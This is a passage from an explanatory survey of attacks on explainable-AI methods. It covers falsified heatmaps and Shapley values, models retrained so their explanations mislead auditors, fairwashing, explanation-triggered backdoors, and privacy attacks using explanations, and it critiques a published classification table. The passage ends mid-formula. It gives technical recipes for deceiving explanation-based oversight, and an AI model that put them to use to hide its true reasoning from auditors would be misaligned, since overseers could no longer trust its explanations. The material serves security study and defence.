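# Attacks on Explainable AI and Attacks That Use It: Classification by Data Type, Explanation Method and Attack Type

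## Explanation methods and the ways they can be attacked

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that aims to give people reasons for a model's outputs. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, an explanation method may show that debt counted most against the applicant. When an image classifier labels a scan malignant, a coloured overlay may mark the region that raised the score. Attackers can falsify these explanations so that people who act on them believe something untrue about the model. They can also use explanations to craft inputs that the model gets wrong, to copy the model, or to recover private data. Pachl, Langer and colleagues call the first kind attacks on XAI and the second kind XAI-enhanced attacks. Their survey, *A View on Vulnerabilites*, sorts published examples of both in a table by data type, explanation method and attack type.

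### Why models come with explanations

Nobody can understand a modern neural network's decision by reading its weights. This is difficult even for a small network. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights. An explanation method instead provides something short, such as a score for each input or a sentence about what would have changed the outcome.

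Regulation accounts for part of the demand. Pachl and colleagues point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and to the EU AI Act, which requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Lawyers have disagreed about how much the GDPR requires. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They still wanted explanations, so that people affected by a decision could understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time.

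Developers also use explanations to catch models that are right for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out data, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have accepted it. The paper's explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, an accident of the dataset.

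Explanations sometimes don't match the model, even when no one has attacked them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which networks with randomised weights produced heatmaps similar to those of the trained network. A heatmap can therefore look sensible but carry little information about the model, which probably makes a falsified one harder to spot.

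### The main groups of methods

In the notation of Pachl and colleagues, f is the model, x is the input, and the explanation function g returns the explanation g(f, x). A prime marks a changed object, so x′ is an altered input and f′ is an altered model. For a classifier, f(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

A local explanation describes the model's behaviour on one input, and a global explanation describes it over a whole class or dataset. The two can differ because a feature that matters a lot overall may hardly matter near a particular input.

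Backpropagation-based methods compute importance by passing derivatives, or similar relevance signals, from the output back through the network's layers. The simplest result is the gradient map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). One backward pass gives the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, and the size of that derivative sets the pixel's brightness on the map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass earlier, typically at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse feature maps. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG image network, which software stretches over the picture.

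Perturbation-based methods need only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. LIME randomly switches off parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output for each variant. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many features, so practical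 versions approximate it. Not all of these use perturbation; Deep SHAP, for example, computes its values by working backwards through the network.

Papers are sometimes inconsistent about which methods need access to the model's internals. Pachl and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods that work on any model without internal information, and a few sentences later among those that require it. Grad-CAM does need internal access, because it uses gradients at a hidden layer.

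A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have succeeded with £45,000. To compute a counterfactual, they search for the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance from the original input x. They raise λ until the model's output f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d, they prefer to add up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread, because this tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

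Their law-school model also shows why an operator might want to tamper with explanations. When the search was limited to the dataset's two codes for race, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which exposed a bias. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race had no effect on the prediction.

Concept-based methods explain predictions through concepts that people recognise, instead of pixels. To represent a concept such as "striped", Kim and colleagues' method TCAV trains a linear classifier to tell pictures of striped things from random pictures by the activations they cause at one layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the network's "zebra" output rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. It is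 a global explanation because it covers the whole class.

Finally, some models are interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should use such models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The other methods here are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on post-hoc explanations, see this separation as a weakness because the explanation is not the computation that produced the prediction, so an adversary can make the two diverge. This strengthens Rudin's case, at least where deception is the concern. Interpretable models don't protect secrecy, however, because anyone who can read a model can copy it.

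### A worked example: one refused loan

Suppose a lender computes a score s = 2a − b, where a is income and b is debt. The two are independent, and the lender has scaled them so that the average applicant has 0 on each. It approves the loan when s ≥ 0. An applicant with slightly above-average income and a lot of debt, x = (0.5, 2), gets s = 1 − 2 = −1 and is refused.

The gradient is (2, −1). One more unit of income raises the score by 2, and one more unit of debt lowers it by 1. Because the model is linear, every applicant gets the same gradient, and a LIME-style linear fit on a and b returns the same two numbers.

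The Shapley calculation starts from the average score, 0. Revealing the income raises the expected score by 1, and then revealing the debt lowers it by 2, to −1. Each feature changes the score by the same amount in the opposite order, so the Shapley values are (1, −2). Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models with independent features, which multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its mean, gives the same values. They add up to −1, which is this applicant's score minus the average.

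The nearest counterfactual lies on the approval line 2a = b. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path to that line follows the gradient, from (0.5, 2) to (0.5 + 2t, 2 − t). The score rises by 5t along this path and has to rise by 1, so t = 0.2 and the counterfactual is (0.9, 1.8). If the lender adds up absolute changes instead, and the two features have the same spread, the nearest counterfactual is (1, 2), which means earning 0.5 more and keeping the same debt.

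The gradient ranks income first and the Shapley values rank debt first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, while the Shapley values measure how far each feature moved this applicant's score from the average. A lender who would rather discuss debt than income can therefore present the Shapley values without falsifying anything.

### Types of attack, and what the attacker can see

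*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines the basic attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a deployed model, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues observed that this resembles a counterfactual explanation, since both look for the smallest change to x that alters the classification, although the adversarial version usually makes tiny changes to many features and produces an image slightly unlike any real one. In the loan example, a dishonest applicant could use the point (0.9, 1.8) as a target, even though it is useful advice for an honest one. Pachl and colleagues also use "evasion" for inputs altered to change the explanation, so the word needs a qualifier in this field.

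In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data, or gets control of the model's parameters, during training. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch.

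Other attacks extract secret information. Model extraction recovers a model's architecture or parameters, or produces a working copy from its answers to queries. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. If that data came from patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals that a person has the disease. Definitions of model inversion vary. Vassilev and colleagues define it as reconstructing a typical member of a class, without recovering actual training records. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, includes reconstructing all or part of a private record, even a single hidden attribute, and counts records that customers submit after training. The wider definition fits explanations better, since a local explanation describes one person's input.

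An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about it and can usually only send queries. Grey-box access covers the cases in between. Noppel and Wressnegger also use these words in a different sense, to describe explanation methods. In that sense, Grad-CAM is white-box because it reads the model's parameters, while LIME is black-box. A service can run a white-box method internally and show the result to a customer who has only black-box access.

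A customer with "black-box" access may still know a lot. Oksuz and colleagues object that the term covers a service that returns only a label, one that adds a counterfactual, and one that returns the full gradient. All three hide the parameters, but for the loan model the gradient is the pair of weights, and anyone who knows the weights and the averages can calculate the applicant's income and debt from the Shapley values. To measure what an explanation adds, they propose comparing the same attacker with and without it, keeping the number of queries and everything else fixed. Many published studies also change the attack procedure, so their headline results overstate the explanation's contribution or make it hard to isolate.

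### Altering or preserving the prediction and the explanation

Noppel and Wressnegger classify manipulations by what happens to the system's two outputs.

| Prediction | Explanation | Name | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Altered | Prediction-preserving attack | The usual output with a false reason |
| Altered | Preserved | Explanation-preserving attack | A wrong output with the usual reason |
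| Altered | Altered | Dual attack | A wrong output with a changed reason |
| Preserved | Preserved | No attack | The usual output with the usual reason |

A prediction-preserving attack on an input changes x to a nearby x′ so that f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(f, x′) is far from g(f, x). Pachl and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a CT scan altered so that the diagnosis stays the same but the highlighted region moves, and a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. *eXIAA* (2025), which presents an attack of this type on images, suggests that such attacks could in some settings be more dangerous than ordinary evasion. That seems plausible, since a check on the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong. The attacker can also leave x unchanged and replace the model with an f′ that makes similar predictions but produces different explanations. An attacker who controls the whole system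 has an even easier option, which is to keep the original model for the predictions and take the explanations from somewhere else.

An explanation-preserving attack suits an attacker who expects an analyst to check the heatmap for signs of tampering, because the heatmap looks the same as usual. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving manipulation as tests of a method's stability. In these tests, the evaluator limits the change to the input and measures how far the targeted output moves.

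An attack's row in the table can depend on the explanation method. Moving the loan applicant from (0.5, 2) to (0.9, 1.8) changes the refusal to an approval. The gradient is still (2, −1), so against a gradient explanation the attack changes the prediction but preserves the explanation. The Shapley values go from (1, −2) to (1.8, −1.8), so against SHAP the same move changes both the prediction and the explanation. In a linear model, small changes to the input have small effects on these explanations, because each Shapley value changes by the weight times the change in its feature, and the gradient stays constant. This is not guaranteed in a deep network, where the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring inputs.

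This scheme does not count a change to the input or the model as an attack if the prediction and the explanation both stay the same, because the user is not deceived. That reasoning applies only to attacks that work by deception. Model extraction, membership inference and model inversion can leave every prediction and explanation unchanged and still cause harm through what the attacker learns from these outputs.

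## A table of published attacks by data type, method and attack

The table by Pachl and colleagues has columns for model extraction, membership inference, model inversion and attacks that deceive. Elisabeth Pachl and Jeanette Miriam Lorenz work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Fabian Langer and Thora Markert work at TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that tests and certifies IT systems. They presented their survey at a 2024 symposium on AI assessment, and the proceedings came out in 2025.

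### How the authors built the table

The survey draws on more than 70 publications and covers work up to March 2024. Pachl and colleagues took papers from three earlier surveys, added notable ones from major machine-learning conferences and journals, and followed citations to find more. They give no search terms and no rule for deciding which papers were notable, so another team repeating the search would probably get a somewhat different list.

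They describe their table as an extension of *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), which reviewed over 50 papers. That paper's table lists 25 attacks, one per row, with the attacker's strategy, datasets, model type and explanation methods. Of these attacks, 23 falsify explanations and two use explanations for membership inference.

Pachl and colleagues turned this list into a grid and added many attacks that use explanations, including ones that mislead a classifier, copy a model or reconstruct private records. The grid makes it much quicker to look up a combination, such as heatmaps on images. However, it leaves out the datasets and model types, which a reader needs to judge whether an attack would work on another system.

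### The rows, the columns and the counts

The rows are ordered first by data type (images, text and numbers, graphs, and audio or other time series) and then by group of explanation methods. Most rows are for local methods, and a few are for global methods, concept-based explanations and interpretable models.

Three of the six columns are for privacy attacks. A fourth is for attacks that use explanations to make a classifier give wrong predictions. The last two are for attacks on explanations. In "model manipulation" the attacker changes the model or the explanation method, and in an "evasion attack" the attacker changes the input. Pachl and colleagues also use the heading "evasion attack" for the fourth column, so the version below has different headings. Each number is a count of papers, and a paper can appear in more than one cell.

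| Data | Explanation method | Model inversion | Model extraction | Membership inference | Misleading the classifier | Falsifying the explanation: changed model | Falsifying the explanation: changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Local, backpropagation-based | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| Images | Local, perturbation-based | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Images | Counterfactual | – | – | – | – | – | – |
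| Images | Global, perturbation-based | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Images | Decision tree | – | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| Images | Concept-based | – | – | – | – | 1† | † |
| Text and numbers | Local, backpropagation-based | 1 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Text and numbers | Local, perturbation-based | 1 | – | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Text and numbers | Counterfactual | – | 2 | 2 | – | 1† | † |
| Text and numbers | Global, backpropagation-based | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
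| Text and numbers | Global, perturbation-based | – | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Text and numbers | Interpretable models | – | – | – | – | 1† | † |
| Graphs | Local, both groups together | – | – | – | 3 | – | 1 |
| Audio and time series | Local, backpropagation-based | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Audio and time series | Local, perturbation-based | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

† One paper, counted once for the last two columns together.

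The counts add up to 80 listings of 62 different papers.

### Crowded cells and empty cells

The first row contains 33 of the 62 papers. The largest cell holds 16 papers in which the attacker changes an image to falsify a backpropagation-based explanation, usually a heatmap. Convenience probably explains much of this pattern. Baniecki and Biecek note that an attacker with access to the model can use differentiation to find small changes to an input that greatly alter its explanation. They also found that attacks concentrated on the earliest and most popular explanation methods, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Of the 11 studies of image explanations they compared, eight used the same dataset, ImageNet.

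Far fewer papers cover other data types. Three cover graphs, and one, by Hoedt and colleagues, covers audio and time series. It appears in two cells because it covers both groups of methods. Only one paper, by Brown and Kvinge, covers concept-based explanations, attacking TCAV and a related tool. Interpretable models have little more coverage, partly because Pachl and colleagues chose to focus on post-hoc methods.

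The better-studied data types also have gaps. The table lists no attacks on counterfactual explanations of image classifiers, or attacks that use them. It lists extraction and membership inference attacks that use counterfactuals for tabular data, but no model inversion attacks that do.

Pachl and colleagues point out most of these gaps. They also report finding no model inversion attacks on text, and they call for research on explanations of reinforcement-learning agents and large language models, neither of which has a row in the table.

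Two of their general remarks don't match their table. They call research on changing the explanation while preserving the prediction "sparse", but by their definitions the last two columns list this research, and they hold 47 of the 80 listings. They may have meant a narrower group, since their examples include fairwashing, in which someone uses a biased model's explanations to make it look fair. They also write that most of the attacks on explanations they found concern perturbation-based methods and the related permutation-based ones. In the table, backpropagation-based methods have 30 such listings and perturbation-based methods have 13, not counting one paper on graph data that covers both.

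### Filing errors

Several papers are in cells that don't match their experiments. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested membership inference through explanations in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. Their attack on gradient explanations worked on two tabular datasets, one of shopping histories and one of hospital stays. It failed on two tabular datasets with fewer features and on the image datasets, where gradients vary widely between images.

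Pachl and colleagues describe this result correctly in their text, but their table lists the paper only under images, once for backpropagation-based methods and once for perturbation-based ones. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing with the perturbation-based method SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They tried LIME, another perturbation-based method, only on the two tabular datasets where the gradient attack had worked. Both of the table's entries for membership inference on images therefore come from failed attacks, while the cell for the successful attack on tabular data is empty. Pachl and colleagues then name membership inference on tabular data as a research gap, possibly because of this mistake.

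Luo and colleagues' attack, which recovers a customer's private inputs from Shapley values, is in the row for global, backpropagation-based methods. The "global" label looks wrong because the attacker needs the explanation of one customer's prediction, which is a local explanation. The "backpropagation-based" label also looks wrong, because Pachl and colleagues themselves give Shapley values as an example of a perturbation-based method. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacked models included random forests, which have no gradients to backpropagate. Moving the paper to the local, perturbation-based row would leave the table with no entry for global, backpropagation-based methods.

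Similarly, the table lists a 2019 fairwashing paper by Aïvodji and colleagues under images and backpropagation-based methods, but Baniecki and Biecek record that its experiments used random forests on tabular data about income and reoffending.

The two columns for attacks on explanations also contain errors. Two of the attacks that Pachl and colleagues list under evasion don't rely on a changed input. Slack and colleagues' 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP replaces a biased model with one that behaves differently when an explanation method probes it. Anders and colleagues' 2020 attack alters the model itself. Baniecki and Biecek call Slack's attack an "adversarial model" and Anders's "model manipulation". Noppel and Wressnegger class Slack's as system manipulation and Anders's as model manipulation. They also class Ali and colleagues' attack on text classifiers as model manipulation, while the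 table lists it under evasion.

Moving these three papers would reduce the largest cell only from 16 to 15, but it would halve the evasion listings for local attributions of text and numbers, from eight to four. The concentration of papers in the first row is real, but a difference of one or two papers between smaller cells means very little.

Some attacks don't fit either column. SHAP starts its calculation from an average over a set of reference data. Baniecki and Biecek tampered with that data in a 2022 attack, and Laberge and colleagues did so in 2023 by choosing a biased sample of it. Neither attack changes the model or the explained input. Baniecki and Biecek class both as data poisoning, but the grid lists the first under model manipulation and the second under evasion. The grid also lists Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations under evasion, although Pachl and colleagues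 cite that work in their text as an example of manipulating the explanation method.

The column for misleading a classifier has a different weakness, which is its definition. Pachl and colleagues write the condition as

x → x′ ⇒ f(x) ≠ f(x′), and either g(f, x) ≈ g(f, x′) or g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′).

The formula requires the new explanation to be either similar to the old one or different from it. Every explanation meets that condition, so the formula describes any ordinary evasion attack. The only real restriction is stated in words, which require the attacker to use knowledge from an explanation method. As a result, the column mixes attackers who use a heatmap to choose which pixels to change with attackers who try to keep the heatmap looking normal.

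At the end of their discussion of this column, Pachl and colleagues mention data poisoning and backdoors, and then write that their review "revealed no previous studies in this field". The wording is unclear, but they seem to mean that nobody had used explanations to improve poisoning or backdoor attacks. Three papers in their own table have titles that contradict this:

- Severi and colleagues, *Explanation-guided backdoor poisoning attacks against malware classifiers* (2021)
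- Xu, Xue and Picek, *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2021)
- Chen and colleagues, *A General Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks Based on Explanation Method* (2022)

The grid has no column for such attacks. The two graph papers are in the column for misleading a classifier, which at least describes their purpose. Severi and colleagues' paper is among the attacks on explanations, even though malware classifiers are the target named in its title. The remark that there are no previous studies is not a reliable guide for a researcher looking for an unexplored topic.

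Goethals and colleagues' paper is a milder case. It is in the membership inference column, but its attacker re-identifies people by matching details in a counterfactual explanation with outside information, without having to find out whether anyone was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues treat this kind of linkage as a separate privacy problem.

The table groups text and numbers in one block, but only five of the block's 23 papers are about text. Two of them use explanations to mislead a text classifier, and three falsify a text classifier's explanations. The other 18 use tabular data or similar numerical features. These include all four of the block's papers on extraction and membership inference, so the block doesn't show that researchers have tried those attacks on text classifiers. The distinction between text and numbers matters because an attacker can raise an income by a tiny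 amount but has to replace or misspell a word.

### What a count measures

A count shows only roughly how much researchers had published on a combination by March 2024. The table omits attacks by Fan, Carbone, Tamam, Sarkar, Tang, and Fang and Choromanska that Noppel and Wressnegger list, although their survey was one of its three sources. A single group can also account for all the papers in a cell. For example, the three papers on extracting image models through perturbation-based explanations have the same first author.

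A high count doesn't mean that a combination is especially dangerous. Pachl and colleagues observe that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, which an insider might have but a customer usually would not. They say that privacy attacks need little prior knowledge or access. Privacy attacks may well be the more practical threat to a company that sells predictions to the public, even though they have 17 listings and attacks on explanations have 47.

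Defences also concentrate on well-studied attacks. Baniecki and Biecek list 21 papers on defending explanations, and eight of them address Ghorbani and colleagues' 2019 attack on image explanations, which is in the largest cell. They found no defence that clearly dealt with backdoors, data poisoning, attacks specific to language, or attacks on concept-based explanations. An attack from the only paper in its cell could therefore be harder to defend against than any from the 16 papers in the largest cell.

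The counts also don't measure how well an attack works, as the failed attempts by Shokri and colleagues show. Oksuz and colleagues compared privacy attacks that use explanations and concluded that no family of explanation methods is uniformly unsafe. In their view, the risk depends on what the explanation reveals, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker wants and already knows. The grid records the attacker's goal and only the broad type of explanation, so two systems in the same cell can face very different risks.

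An empty cell is even weaker evidence of safety. Some cells are empty because the attack would be trivial, as with copying an interpretable model, and others because researchers had not yet studied the attack. Oksuz and colleagues, who checked for new work up to August 2026, reviewed 25 privacy attacks, about twice as many as the table contains. One of these attacks uses explanations to copy graph models, which fills a cell that was empty in 2024. New work has also appeared in crowded areas. The attack in *eXIAA*, from November 2025, resembles those in the largest cell but treats the model as a black box.

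Model inversion from counterfactuals was still missing in 2026. None of the four inversion studies that Oksuz and colleagues found uses a counterfactual explanation. It seems more likely that researchers have neglected this attack than that counterfactuals are safe from it, because a counterfactual stays close to a real person's data and often leaves most of it unchanged. In the earlier loan example, one counterfactual for the refused applicant was (1, 2), where 2 is the applicant's exact debt. A thief who stole the explanation and knew that only income had changed could read the debt from it.

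## Images: falsifying the heatmap while the prediction stays the same

The attacks in the table's largest cell change an image in ways a person can't see. An attacker who controls the model can instead retrain it to produce false heatmaps, even for images the attacker has never seen.

### Changing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced this kind of attack. In the notation used earlier, their attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

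D(g(f, x), g(f, x′)),

where D measures how much the heatmap has changed. No pixel value may move by more than a limit ε, and the predicted class has to stay the same.

D has three versions. The top-k version lowers the importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre version moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. The targeted version raises the importance of a region the attacker picks, and is the only one that lets the attacker choose what the heatmap highlights.

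The attacker works out which direction of change in each pixel would increase D, moves every pixel a small step that way, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this 300 times. The attacker then keeps the image with the largest D among those whose label did not change. Predicting how a gradient map will change requires second derivatives, but most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The graph of a ReLU is two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. During the search, Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that stays close to it. They then tested the finished images on the original network.

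The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs and the SqueezeNet network. It tested attacks on simple gradient maps and on two methods that compare the image with a reference image, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Every image kept its label. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the heatmaps far more than random noise did, and integrated gradients was the most robust method. In one example of the targeted attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the heatmap moved to a cloud above it. Each image needs its own target region, so there is no average result for the targeted attack, and the examples don't show how often it works.

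Random noise also changed the heatmaps a lot. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Reading these heatmaps pixel by pixel is therefore unreliable even without an attacker.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker much finer control. Their attacker chooses a complete target heatmap t and minimises

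‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

The first term is small when the new heatmap looks like t, and the second is small when the model's output has barely changed. The number γ sets the balance between them. The second term covers the scores for all classes, which is stricter than keeping the predicted label the same, so a user who checks the model's confidence would notice nothing either. The published formula has no term for the size of the change to the image, but Dombrowski and colleagues checked this separately with three similarity measures and found the altered images very close to the originals.

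"Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" tests an attack on six explanation methods, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The target for each image was the heatmap of another randomly chosen image, so a picture of a dog might receive the heatmap of a cat. On the VGG-16 network, the attack reproduced the targets closely for all six methods, and every image kept its classification. Results were comparable on three other networks, and the attack also succeeded on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images. In the best-known example, the heatmap contains a written message saying that the explanation was manipulated.

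Both attacks need white-box access because the attacker has to compute gradients through the model and the explanation method. The attacker therefore has to know which method the user will run.

### Why a small change can move a heatmap so far

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two pixel values, p and q. For the input (1.01, 1.00), the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient heatmap assigns all the importance to p. Changing each pixel by 0.01 to get (1.00, 1.01) leaves the score at 1.01 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), so the heatmap now assigns all the importance to q.

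Dombrowski and colleagues explain this through the shape of the model's output surface, the set of all inputs that give the same output as x. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, so they can change the gradient's direction only where the surface bends. In the two-pixel example, the surface is two straight lines that meet at a corner, and the attack moves the input around that corner. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of many flat pieces with sharp edges between them.

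For networks with softplus units, they proved a limit on how far the heatmap can move:

change in heatmap ≤ |λ| · d ≤ β · C · d.

Here the heatmap is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images. C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply each softplus unit bends. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the limit becomes too large to restrict how much the heatmap can change. The distance d can also be much longer than the straight-line distance between the images, so images that look identical can have very different heatmaps.

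The theorem shows that low curvature rules out a large change in the heatmap, but it does not prove that an attacker can find such a change when curvature is high. It also covers only gradient maps, although the experiments suggest that something similar holds for methods that pass relevance scores back through the network.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of pixels matters, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the larger ImageNet ones. Their simplest illustration, a network with a single nonlinear unit, doesn't fully show the effect on a heatmap, because the gradient changes by the same factor at every pixel and the heatmap looks the same after rescaling. A heatmap can change shape only if the network has at least two units that respond to different pixels, as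 in the example with p and q.

They also point out that the explanation method has made no mistake, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct gradients for their inputs. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help the user much. A doctor who looks at a highlighted region wrongly assumes that the same region would matter in a scan that looks identical.

### An attack that needs only predictions and heatmaps

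*eXIAA* requires much less access. The attacker sends an image, for example of a dog, to the service and notes the class with the second-highest score, for example "cat". The attacker then picks the picture that the model classifies most confidently from a collection of cat pictures and requests its heatmap. Finally, the attacker takes the pixels ranked highest in this heatmap and blends them faintly into the dog picture at the same positions. The attack takes a single step and uses no gradients, but it needs a suitable collection of images and a service that returns full heatmaps.

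The experiments used ImageNet pictures, three explanation methods and two networks, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. The change in a heatmap is the sum of the absolute changes at every pixel, divided by the total importance in the original heatmap. The baseline is the change caused by random noise at the same nominal strength. In one setting, the attack blended in the top 10% of the pixel values with positive importance at a weight of 3%. Against the explanation method DeepLIFT SHAP, this changed the transformer's heatmaps by 71.9%, compared with 31.5% for noise. On ResNet-18 the figures were 37.6% and 35.4%. With only the top 1%, noise changed ResNet-18's heatmaps more than the attack did.

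At equal strength, the attack disturbs the prediction more than noise does, so it may be fairer to compare them at an equal change in the model's confidence. The paper's tables allow this, and most of the attack's advantage then disappears. On the transformer, when confidence changes by about 2.2 percentage points, the heatmap changes by 120.5% under the attack and 114.4% under noise. On ResNet-18, at about 2.5 points, it changes by 67.4% under the attack and 72.1% under noise. The noise in these pairs had a higher nominal strength, so people might notice it more easily. Still, the results are better evidence that these heatmaps are unstable than that the attack is particularly good at exploiting that instability.

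The attacker also can't choose what the new heatmap will highlight. Even if the pixel differences add up to a large total, the heatmap may only have become speckled, which could make a user suspicious. To draw a radiologist's attention to a particular wrong spot, as in the earlier CT example, an attacker would need something closer to the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, and the access it requires.

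### Changing the model instead

An attacker who can retrain the model doesn't have to touch any images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet and trained them a little further with the loss

classification error + λ · explanation penalty.

The first part keeps the model accurate. The second part, weighted by λ, is a penalty that is small when the heatmaps look the way the attacker wants. One version of the penalty moves the heatmap towards a fixed region, such as the border of the picture, whatever the picture shows. A second lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third shifts the heatmap's centre. A fourth swaps the heatmaps of two classes, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

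Heo and colleagues trained VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 against Grad-CAM and against layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance scores back from the output. They tested the first three penalties on 10,000 images held out from training and counted successes using thresholds they had set themselves. The success rate was above 50% in 17 of the 18 combinations of penalty, method and network. The attack that hid the top-ranked pixels from Grad-CAM succeeded on at least 96% of images with every network. Swapping the heatmaps of two classes was less reliable. Against LRP, it worked on about 95% of test images with VGG19, about a third with ResNet50 and none with DenseNet121.

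The manipulated models lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer who receives only the finished model would have trouble noticing this loss and would have no original heatmaps for comparison.

In at least one case, a manipulated model still relied on the regions its original heatmap highlighted, so the new heatmap was false. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet121 because retraining could have changed what the model relied on, which would have made the new heatmap correct. They disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the prediction weakened. Disturbing the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highest hurt the manipulated model about as much as it hurt the original model. Disturbing those that the new heatmap ranked highest did less harm than disturbing random pixels.

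*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why a model's gradients can change while its predictions stay the same. Real photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations. The paper uses a theorem from geometry that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any chosen slope perpendicular to the surface. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every real photograph, a model that reads only the first pixel and a model that reads only the second will agree on all of them. Accuracy tests on real photographs therefore won't distinguish the models, even though their gradient maps highlight different pixels.

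Attacks on one explanation method sometimes carried over to others. Models trained to fool LRP often produced altered Grad-CAM heatmaps too, while training against Grad-CAM had less effect on LRP. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues' models lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's five best guesses) before their false SmoothGrad heatmaps looked convincing.

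### Heatmaps that change only when a trigger is present

A model whose heatmaps always highlight the border will look odd to anyone who examines a few of them. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid this by hiding the false explanation behind a trigger. For each training image they minimise

(1 − λ) · classification error + λ · distance between g(f′, x) and r,

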